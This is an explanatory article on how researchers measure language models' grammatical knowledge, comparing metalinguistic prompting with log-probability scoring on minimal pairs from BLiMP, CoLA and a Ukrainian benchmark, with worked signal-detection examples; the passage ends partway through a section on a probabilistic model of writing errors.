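# Measuring what language models know about grammar: forced-choice classification and probability-based tests

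## What does it mean to test a language model's grammar?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. At any point in a passage, it can give a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Nobody programs the rules of English into these models, yet the text they produce is nearly always grammatical, and for about a decade linguists and computer scientists have studied how much grammar a model learns from predicting words. Their interest is partly practical and partly comes from an old dispute in linguistics over whether a learner could get the grammar of a language from exposure alone or needs some of that knowledge from birth.

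Researchers cannot observe a grammar directly, in a person or in a program, so they have to infer it from things they can measure. With people, they usually collect judgements about sentences. With language models, they can also use the probabilities the model assigns. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how judgements and probabilities relate to grammar and to each other.

### Grammaticality, acceptability and probability

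The standard illustration dates from the 1950s. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), set two strings of words side by side:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but only the first is an English sentence. Its adjectives come before the noun, its plural verb matches its plural subject, and its adverb is in a normal place. The second has the same words in reverse order. Chomsky pointed out that English speakers read the first with the normal intonation of a sentence and the second with a falling intonation on each word, as if reading out unrelated words. He also thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in the first had ever occurred together before. If so, counting word sequences would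 not distinguish the two, and he concluded that how often a string occurs has no general relation to whether it is grammatical.

A sentence is grammatical, in this sense, if it follows the rules of the language as linguists define them. Its acceptability is how natural it sounds to speakers, which depends on meaning, length and familiarity as well as on grammar. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, describe acceptability as something experimenters can measure by asking people to rate sentences, and grammaticality as a theoretical notion that the ratings give evidence about. A sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable, like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which almost nobody can follow. An ungrammatical sentence can also seem acceptable, like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", where many readers will not notice the error.

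Probability is different from acceptability. As Lau and colleagues explain, the probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence picked at random will be exactly that one. The probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to one, and there are infinitely many sentences, so each has a tiny probability. They give the example of a sentence about hunters and their firepower that occurs once in the British National Corpus, a collection of almost five million sentences. Speakers found it acceptable, rating it 3.69 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, but it would be very surprising to find it again in a second collection of the same size. Probability also depends on vocabulary and length. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the yak sentence is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Longer sentences are generally less probable than short ones, for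 reasons unrelated to grammar.

So a low probability is not a sign of bad grammar. Chomsky took this as a reason to leave probability out of the study of grammar. Modern tests use probability again, mostly by comparing sentences so similar that differences in length and vocabulary nearly cancel out.

### How a model gives a sentence a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

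Take "The moon emerges", a toy sentence from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, and suppose that each word is one token. The figures here are invented. Say the model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "moon" a probability of 0.002 after "The", and "emerges" a probability of 0.001 after "The moon". Then:

P(The moon emerges) = 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

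That is a probability of one in ten million for three short words. Because the numbers shrink so fast, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, a procedure called log-probability scoring. The natural logarithms of the three figures are −3.00, −6.21 and −6.91, which add up to −16.12. A total closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

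Changing the last word gives "The moon emerge", which breaks the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. The first two words keep their probabilities. If the model gives "emerge" a probability of 0.00002 there, the logarithm of that probability is −10.82 and the total is −20.03. The difference between the two totals, called the margin, is 3.91, so the model gives the grammatical version fifty times the probability of the ungrammatical one.

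What such numbers mean depends on how the model was trained. A base model, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has been trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They usually show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward it for answers that human or automatic raters score highly (reinforcement learning). Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three OpenAI models that show these stages in turn: text-curie-001 was essentially a plain text predictor, text-davinci-002 also had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 had reinforcement learning on top of that.

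The extra training teaches a chat model to answer a question, whereas a base model continues the text, which might mean writing an answer or more exam questions. The extra training also shifts the model's probabilities, so they no longer reflect only what people tend to write.

### Three ways to test one rule

Most tests use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and one not. In Hu and Levy's example, "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not, because "every child" takes a singular verb. There are three common ways to test whether a model has learned this rule.

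A researcher can ask about a single sentence. Hu and Levy ask "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", then give one sentence from the pair and tell the model to respond with Yes or No. A model that applies the rule should favour "Yes" for the sentence with "has" and "No" for the one with "have". Because it never sees the two sentences together, it needs some standard of what counts as good English as well as the rule about verbs.

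The researcher can also show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask for the number of the better English sentence. The model then does not need an absolute standard, but it still has to understand the question, compare two sentences in the same prompt, and match its preference to the right number. Questions about a pair of sentences and about a single sentence are both forms of metalinguistic prompting, which means asking a model in words about the grammaticality of sentences.

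In the remaining method, the researcher feeds the model "Every child has studied" and, separately, "Every child have studied", adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and counts the sentence with the higher total as the model's choice. The input contains no question, no request for a judgement, and no mention of the word "grammatical". The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide, so Hu and Levy had to leave ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their study.

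A variant of the probability comparison compares only the probabilities of the words where the two sentences first differ, such as "has" and "have" after "Every child". The result can differ from that of comparing whole sentences, because later words also affect a sentence's total probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "The cats are numerous". A model might assign this sentence a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", even if it wrongly gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats". When the paper compared the methods on the same material, though, the overall results were broadly similar.

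### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Researchers use different names for the probability comparison. Hu and colleagues call it probability-based evaluation and contrast it with asking the model directly. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, treat the same kind of test as classification. They use the term "traditional forced-choice task" for choosing whichever of two words has the higher probability under the model.

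Usage of "forced-choice" is just as mixed elsewhere. Warstadt and colleagues used it for the task they gave to paid human judges, who picked the better sentence of a pair, and said that this task mirrored what the models did. The test suite in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) turns the same sentence pairs into a multiple-choice problem, but log-probability per token decides each item. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) applies the term both to picking one sentence of a pair and to labelling a single sentence.

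The two groups label tests by different features. Hu and colleagues focus on the source of the signal, which may be the model's reply to a question or the probabilities it assigns to the sentences themselves. Vázquez Martínez and Yang object to reducing the result to a right-or-wrong choice between options, so their label describes how much of the signal the score keeps. A test can use probabilities and still discard most of the information in them. The moon pair, with its margin of 3.91, earns one point in such a test, and so does a pair with a margin of 0.01.

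The literature is easier to follow if the source of a test's signal is kept separate from the kind of score it produces. Metalinguistic prompting and log-probability scoring are sources of signal. Forced-choice classification is best used as the name for a kind of score, covering any test that keeps only a discrete answer, whether that is a label for a sentence, a pick between two sentences, or the winner of a probability comparison. The common test with minimal pairs is then both log-probability scoring and forced-choice classification.

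Hu and colleagues also measured the difference in probability between the two sentences of each pair, and compared it with how much higher people had rated the grammatical one. Researchers who prompt a model can also read the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No", as Hu and Levy did, if they have access to them.

### CoLA and BLiMP

Two collections of test sentences shaped the field. The earlier one is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman released in 2018 and published in a journal the year after. It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics textbooks, articles and other works. Each sentence is labelled with the judgement of the linguist who used it as an example, and about 70 per cent are labelled acceptable. The model's task is to classify each sentence as acceptable or not.

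CoLA's compilers deliberately left out sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". They also left out violations of schoolbook rules, like the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, because native speakers do not learn those rules naturally. When five doctoral students in linguistics each judged 200 of CoLA's sentences, they agreed with its acceptability labels 86.1 per cent of the time on average.

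CoLA makes it hard to measure what a language model already knows about grammar. A plain language model only gives probabilities, and there is no agreed way to decide from a single sentence's probability whether the sentence is acceptable. Researchers therefore trained an extra classifier on several thousand of CoLA's labelled sentences and tested it on the rest. If the classifier did well, they could not tell how much of its skill came from the language model rather than the labels.

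BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, needs no classifier because it compares a model's probabilities for two sentences, one acceptable and one not. It was published in 2020 and has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair are equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some pairs test simple agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself"). Others test subtler limits on word order ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). A model's score is the percentage of the 67,000 pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

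BLiMP checked its material by paying online workers to choose between the two sentences in each of five pairs from every set, with twenty people judging each pair. The majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4 per cent of the time, and individual workers matched it 88.6 per cent of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent. A much simpler model that used only counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2 per cent, which suggests that local word patterns are of limited help on this test.

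BLiMP has since become the usual benchmark. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Only 42 of the articles used a ready-made benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP. In the scores they gathered, the best model was at or above the human level in 7 of 11 categories. Similar collections of pairs exist for Chinese, Russian and Dutch. Pair tests also make up most of the evaluation in BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train models on roughly the amount of language a child hears. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the test sentences for their implausible meanings and lack of structural variety.

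Whether the format is a question or a probability comparison, tests like these need a bad sentence for the model to reject. Many grammatical choices do not supply one:

- The dog won't stand up properly.
- A dog won't stand up properly.

"The dog" and "a dog" are both grammatical. Vázquez Martínez and Yang quote a conversation in which a mother asks, "Is it the dog or the little boy?", and her child answers with "the dog". "A dog" would have been a strange reply because the mother had just mentioned the dog, but it would have been a natural answer if someone had asked the child what was wrong with a toy farm. This is a functional choice, a choice between two grammatical forms that depends on meaning or context. A well-formedness test checks only whether a sentence breaks a rule, so it would accept both answers, and it would leave out the mother's question, which determines which answer fits.

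## Why can asking a model for a judgement understate what it knows?

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical can give a misleading result even when the sentence plainly breaks a rule. Suppose a model gives "Every child has studied" a far higher probability than "Every child have studied", but answers "Yes" when a researcher asks whether each is grammatical. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that the model had never learned the rule, even though its predictions follow it.

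### What the question requires

A model needs more than knowledge of a grammatical rule to judge a sentence correctly. It also has to know what "grammatically correct" means, including that a sentence can be grammatical without being true or sensible, as in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It then has to judge the sentence and give one of the permitted answers, which a base model may not do because it only continues the text. If "Yes" is much more likely than "No" for every sentence, a small difference in the probability of "Yes" between good and bad sentences won't show in the model's answers.

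Psychologists who study children use the term task demands for the abilities a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can talk, so a test that required them to say the word would badly underestimate what they understand. Task demands are different from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes the demands, because the child also has to read. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea of task demands to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They compared higher-demand and lower-demand versions of four kinds of task, including grammaticality judgements, and models scored lower on the higher-demand versions. The gap was widest for models with less training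 and fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Letting the model reason in words before it answers does not necessarily fix this. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that several models, when asked which of two sentences is more acceptable, typically began by paraphrasing or translating them, and the paraphrase often obscured the grammatical detail that mattered. For instance, a model that restates "Every child have studied" as "All the children have studied" removes the error before it judges the sentence.

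People also favour one answer. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for its size in people. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning rather than grammar, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

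### The dispute over 80 sentences

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reports the best-known case of models failing such questions. In the winter of 2022–23, Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

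The sentences covered eight constructions, several of which people also get wrong. One was plural attraction, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Another was centre embedding, where clauses nest inside each other. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but without "bit" it becomes "The rat the cat the dog chased died", which is ungrammatical, though readers often fail to notice. The others were anaphora (words like "themselves"), comparatives, surplus pronouns in relative clauses, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, adjective order and adverb order. Each construction had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. The researchers asked about every sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model. They also asked 80 native speakers of English, each of whom judged the sentences for one construction ten times.

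The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time overall. All three answered "Yes" more often than "No", and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Because exactly half the sentences were grammatical, a model's overall accuracy and its share of "Yes" answers are enough to calculate its accuracy on each half. The last two columns below come from that calculation.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
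|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

So text-davinci-003 scored very well on grammatical sentences and very badly on ungrammatical ones because it tended to answer "Yes" to both. Random variation does not explain this pattern. The models did sometimes change their answers when a sentence was repeated, but when Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "Yes" rose to 85 per cent. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. They also became more consistent as a sentence was repeated, which the models did not.

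Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell possible English from impossible English, and they anticipated the reply that the models had not understood the task. Part of their answer was that the models gave no error message or warning that they could not handle the request. This is weak evidence that the models understood, since a chat model can misread a question and still answer it fluently. Dentella and colleagues also argued that if critics may dismiss any test that works on people as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language can never be shown to be false. This is a fair objection to excusing models from tests altogether, but it has much less force if there is another test that the models could also fail.

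Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, ran such a test on the same materials. They built a minimal pair around every sentence and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Accuracy was at or near 100 per cent on every construction except centre embedding. People also had trouble with centre embedding, scoring 47.1 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The lower a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) relative to its partner's, the more of the human participants had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

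Hu and colleagues also re-examined the human answers and found that some of the supposed errors were probably differences between speakers. In the anaphora sentences, "themselves" was marked wrong when it referred to one person. One group of participants agreed, and another accepted every sentence. For adverb order, 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key marked as ungrammatical.

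In the original experiment, people pressed one of two keys while the models could reply freely. Hu and colleagues then asked the models again, using the wording people had seen and an instruction to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants against the original answer key. Prior exposure may have helped, since the test sentences were online by the time this reanalysis came out. Text-davinci-003 lost its bias but still scored near chance, so its preference for "yes" was only part of the reason it had done poorly.

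The original experiment shows how three models answered a question. It is much weaker evidence about their grammar, because at least two of them gave the correct sentence the higher probability nearly every time. A valid objection remains that people in the experiment judged sentences one at a time, whereas the probability test compares two sentences.

### One judge, three scores

We can work out how much that difference matters with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for separating how well somebody can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". The example below uses invented numbers.

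Suppose a judge, human or machine, forms a noisy impression of each sentence as a number, which tends to be higher for better sentences. The numbers for bad sentences form a bell curve, those for good sentences form another of the same width centred a little higher, and the two overlap. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′, and it represents what the judge knows. In this example, d′ is 1.5.

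To answer "yes" or "no" about a single sentence, the judge also needs a threshold. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two peaks, so c = 0 means no bias and a negative c means a readiness to say "yes". If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre, then:

Accuracy on good sentences = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Accuracy on bad sentences = Φ(d′/2 + c)

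With c = 0, accuracy is Φ(0.75), or about 77 per cent, on both good and bad sentences. Shifting the threshold towards "yes", to c = −1, raises accuracy on good sentences to Φ(1.75), about 96 per cent, but lowers it on bad ones to Φ(−0.25), about 40 per cent, so the average falls to 68 per cent.

Finally, suppose the judge sees one good and one bad sentence together and has to pick the better one. The judge needs no threshold. It picks the sentence that gives the stronger impression, and is wrong only when noise has put the bad sentence ahead. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the accuracy is Φ(1.5/√2), or about 86 per cent.

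| Task | Good sentences | Bad sentences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, no bias | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| One sentence, threshold shifted towards "yes" | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| Two sentences, pick the better one | | | 86% |

The judge's knowledge is the same in all three rows, so the nine-point gap between 77 and 86 comes purely from the format. A researcher who attributes the whole gap between a yes/no score and a score on pairs to hidden knowledge overestimates that knowledge. Real minimal pairs probably help even more, because the two sentences share most of their words, and anything odd about those words affects both impressions and cancels out in the comparison.

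The same arithmetic applies to text-davinci-003, though only roughly, because it requires pooling eight constructions and assuming bell curves. The model said "Yes" to 95 per cent of good sentences and 84 per cent of bad ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.64. (Dentella and colleagues report a similar overall figure, 0.63.) With that sensitivity, removing the bias would raise accuracy from 56 to about 63 per cent, and asking the model to choose between paired sentences would raise it to about 68. Comparing the probabilities of the paired sentences gave a score near 100. The format and the "yes" bias seem to explain less than half of the gap between 56 and nearly 100 per cent, although the shared words in the pairs must account for some of the rest.

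### Further from the next word, further from the probabilities

A cleaner comparison keeps the format fixed and changes only whether the researcher asks or measures. Hu and Levy did this as part of a set of four experiments, which they arranged by how far each task is from what a language model does anyway, namely predict the next word:

1. Predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large".
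2. Say which of two words is the likelier ending, as with "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the".
3. Judge whether a single sentence is a good sentence of English.
4. Say which of two sentences is the better one.

For each task, Hu and Levy read the answer directly from the model's probabilities and also asked the model for it in three ways. The simplest wording was a short question. Another described the model as a helpful writing assistant and gave it an instruction. The most roundabout one put the question after the sentence, so more text separated the sentence from the point where the model had to answer. Besides text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, they tested three sizes of Flan-T5, a family of models that Google had trained to follow instructions. They took the sentence pairs for the two grammar tasks from BLiMP and a similar collection called SyntaxGym.

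Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score. In the third task, format can partly explain the difference, because the direct method compared two sentences while each question asked about only one. Every model that scored above chance did better on the questions when it saw both sentences. In the fourth task, both methods compared two sentences, so format cannot explain the difference.

Hu and Levy then checked whether the two methods agreed item by item. They correlated the direct margin for each pair with the corresponding margin between the model's possible answers. Agreement was closest for simple questions about the next word. It generally weakened as the task moved away from word prediction, and weakened further as the wording became less direct. If the answers simply reflected the probabilities, an extra sentence of instructions should have made little difference.

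Asking a model for a judgement does not always do worse than measuring probabilities directly. In a small follow-up in Mandarin with text-davinci-003, asking about sentence pairs scored about 80 per cent, against about 60 for direct measurement. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, may score an isolated Chinese sentence badly, and that the Chinese text of the question gave it helpful context. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used three types of question and a direct measurement to test what sentences imply rather than whether they are grammatical. The questions generally did better than the probabilities, and no type of question was consistently the best, so the earlier ranking of prompts does not hold for every subject.

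Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about a rule is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the rule. They draw on linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models, because a person who slips can recover with more time and a model cannot, so its errors are errors of competence. His point holds for a single prediction, but it does not explain why the same model gets the same pair of sentences right when tested by its probabilities and wrong when prompted.

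### Do the answers report the probabilities?

Linguists have long relied on introspection, asking speakers about sentences and treating the answers as evidence of the grammar in the speakers' heads. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models can do something similar by checking whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular.

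They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They asked about the pairs in eight ways, including "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" All the models beat chance by both methods, so they understood the questions to some degree.

However, the two methods often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two methods that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of items even if their errors are unrelated. Song and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They found a kappa of about 0.25.

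Low agreement alone does not rule out introspection. If a model has faint access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match another model's. But a model also resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so some advantage is to be expected without introspection. The comparison therefore included near-twins, versions of the OLMo models that differ only in the random seed, which here set the order of the training data. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict its twin's.

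Song and colleagues found that a model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no advantage in predicting the model's own probabilities beyond what similarity explained. The same was true in a second experiment on word prediction, which included random strings of words that have no right answer for all the models to converge on. Song and colleagues call this a null result, and larger or closed models might behave differently. They also found that models with 70 billion parameters or more were more accurate when asked for a judgement than when tested by their probabilities.

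A model's answer to a grammar question seems to draw on real knowledge of English, but not the same knowledge that shapes its predictions, or at least not in the same way. Training text contains many statements about grammar, in textbooks and in corrections of other people's writing, and a model could learn to answer from those without using the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether those probabilities reflect the grammatical rule.

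### Position bias, and a test in Ukrainian

Showing a model both sentences removes the lean towards "Yes", but the model may instead favour whichever answer comes first, or the letter A, regardless of which sentence is there. Suppose that a preference for "A" contributes 3 units of log-probability and the grammatical difference contributes 1. With the good sentence as A, the model favours A by 4 and is right. With the good sentence as B, it favours A by 2 and is wrong. It scores 50 per cent although the grammatical difference shifts its preference towards the good sentence both times. Asking in both orders and averaging the margins in favour of the good sentence, +4 and −2, cancels the preference for "A" and gives +1, a correct answer.

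Hu and Levy, and Song and colleagues, averaged over both orders for this reason. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared the two methods in 101 languages but showed each pair in only one order, with the good sentence first in half of the pairs. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 80.9 per cent by probability and 54.5 per cent when asked, close to the 50 per cent it would get by always naming the same number.

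*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) measures the order effect in its own right. The study uses 1,444 minimal pairs, each with a standard and a non-standard version, covering six points of standard Ukrainian. Subject–verb agreement served as a control because models already handle it well. The other five were adjective–noun agreement, numeral–noun agreement, the case a verb requires, calques (phrases copied piece by piece from Russian), and the vocative, the form of a name used to address somebody. For example, "Oleh, come in" is "Olezhe, zaidy" in standard Ukrainian, but a non-standard speaker might use the ordinary form of the name and say "Oleh, zaidy".

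A program generated the pairs from templates and word lists, and the researchers used published reference works to determine which version was standard. Two of the researchers, both native speakers, then rated a quarter of the pairs without the answer key. They agreed with each other on 98.1 per cent of these. Both rejected four pairs from the same item, so the whole item was removed.

They scored 19 open models, of up to 12 billion parameters, by sentence probability and by a question in Ukrainian that the models answered with "A" or "B". They asked the question with each pair of sentences in both orders, and measured order consistency as the share of pairs on which a model chose the same sentence both times. Random choice would give about 0.5. The average was 0.242, and ten of the 19 models scored below 0.05, meaning they named the same letter almost every time, whichever sentence it stood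 for. All eight base models, including two with 12 billion parameters, scored below 0.2. The four models above 0.6 were all post-trained, but three small post-trained models were among the ten below 0.05.

Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that prompted accuracy for such models measures answer position and not grammar, but their method suggests otherwise. Their main example is the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, which scored 0.846 when prompted despite an order consistency of only 0.192. They computed prompted accuracy from the average of the margins in the two orders, which cancels any preference for a letter, however strong. The score of 0.846 must therefore come from the content of the sentences, though not necessarily from their grammar. The preference would lower the score if each pair were presented only once. The model was right on every pair it answered consistently and right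 in only one order on each of the others, so asking once in a random order would have given about 0.60. The model scored 0.801 by sentence probability. It is still good practice to present every pair in both orders and not to trust single answers from a model whose answers change when the sentences swap places.

The averages for all 19 models show a lower score for asking on everything except the vocative.

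| Point of grammar | Asked, both orders | Sentence probability | Advantage of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case after verb | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.120 |
| Subject–verb agreement (control) | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.113 |
| Calques | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.092 |
| Numeral with noun | 0.756 | 0.845 | 0.089 |
| Adjective agreement | 0.785 | 0.869 | 0.084 |
| Vocative | 0.325 | 0.153 | −0.172 |

The two methods mostly agreed for models that answered the question consistently. Of the four models with a consistency above 0.6, three showed no significant difference between asking for a judgement and measuring probabilities. The fourth, a post-trained Gemma 3 4B, did slightly better on the probability measure.

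The vocative is the exception. Its score of 0.153 is far worse than guessing, so the models gave the non-standard form the higher probability about six times in seven. Vocative forms are on average about half a token longer, which lowers their total probability, but dividing by the number of tokens raises the average score only to 0.323. For the 16 models without extra Ukrainian training, the score was 0.079 by total probability and 0.227 per token.

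Training on more Ukrainian text raised Gemma 3 12B's score on the vocative from 0.267 to 0.560 in a version called Lapa, while the control stayed at 1.000. Babarytskyi and colleagues think some of the remaining failures, at least for the calques, occur because the nonstandard forms are so common. Journalists routinely write "pidniaty pytannia" for raising an issue, though the handbooks recommend "porushyty pytannia", and even the models with extra Ukrainian training picked the standard phrase only a quarter of the time. Probability scoring reflects what people tend to write, so when a large share of writers depart from the standard, a model can fail the test even if it has learned their habits perfectly.

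The pairs are short and built from a few templates, only eight of them for the vocative, and the researchers tried a single wording of the question, so the exact figures may not hold for other sentences or wordings. Unlike the other models, the post-trained version of Lapa chose the standard vocative much more often when asked than when tested by sentence probability. When asked, it got 98.6 per cent of all pairs right, with the margins averaged over both orders. That leaves about 20 errors in total, so even if all of them were on the vocative, it chose the standard form in at least 93 per cent of the 300 vocative pairs. By sentence probability, it favoured the standard form in 58 per cent.

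## Why does a sentence's probability say anything about its grammar?

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences tests a model's grammar only if researchers can separate the effect of a grammatical error from everything else that makes a sentence improbable. Many linguists doubt that they can. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky predicted that ranking word sequences of equal length by their statistical resemblance to English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list. Katzir wrote in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in the text that models learn from, so a model might have learned only which sentences are rare.

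Examples that support Chomsky are easy to find. In slides for a talk, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns the grammatical sentence "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" about eight times the probability of the same words in reverse order. But it also assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired".

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) tested this objection in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. They argue that if probability is informative about grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They took the probabilities that Hu and Frank had collected from 13 open models, for the sentences of Dentella and colleagues and for BLiMP, and looked for the threshold that classified the most sentences correctly. The best thresholds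 were only 55 to 61 per cent accurate, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the best thresholds reached 60 and 58 per cent, about the same as these models had scored when Dentella and colleagues asked them directly for grammaticality judgements.

Yet the same two models had almost always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Any account of how probability relates to grammar needs to explain both results.

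### Messages and errors

The most detailed attempt comes from Hu and colleagues, in the paper that supplied the moon sentences. They accept that probability and grammaticality are different things, and ask how the two would be related in a large body of text if people wrote it in a certain way. In their model of writing, a writer starts with a message, and some messages are far more common than others. The writer then puts the message into words, usually correctly but occasionally with an error. The probability of a string of words is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

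P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer follows the rules of the language and 0 if the writer makes an error. The sum runs over every message and both values of g. The probability of an error, ε (epsilon), is small.

To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, but they count as two messages. A grammatical sentence then has exactly one message that it expresses correctly, and nearly all of its probability comes from writers who meant that message and made no error. That probability is (1 − ε) × P(m), and since ε is small:

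log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical string, s′, does not express any message correctly, so all of its probability comes from errors. Errors usually leave a sentence close to what the writer intended, so most of it comes from messages whose correct wording is a single error away. This gives:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

In this formula m is the message of the grammatical partner. The term A takes account of two further things, namely how many different errors the writer could have made instead, and how common all the messages one error away from s′ are compared with m. Hu and colleagues treat A as a constant. Subtracting the second formula from the first removes log P(m), and the margin between the two sentences is:

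log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

The two sentences in a pair share a message, so its probability cancels and the margin depends on how improbable the error is. If two sentences have different messages, the probabilities of those messages also affect the margin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), another has a probability of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), and a particular error has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in either (so ε and A together come to 10⁻³).

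| Message | Said correctly | Said with the error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 |
| Rare | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.91 |

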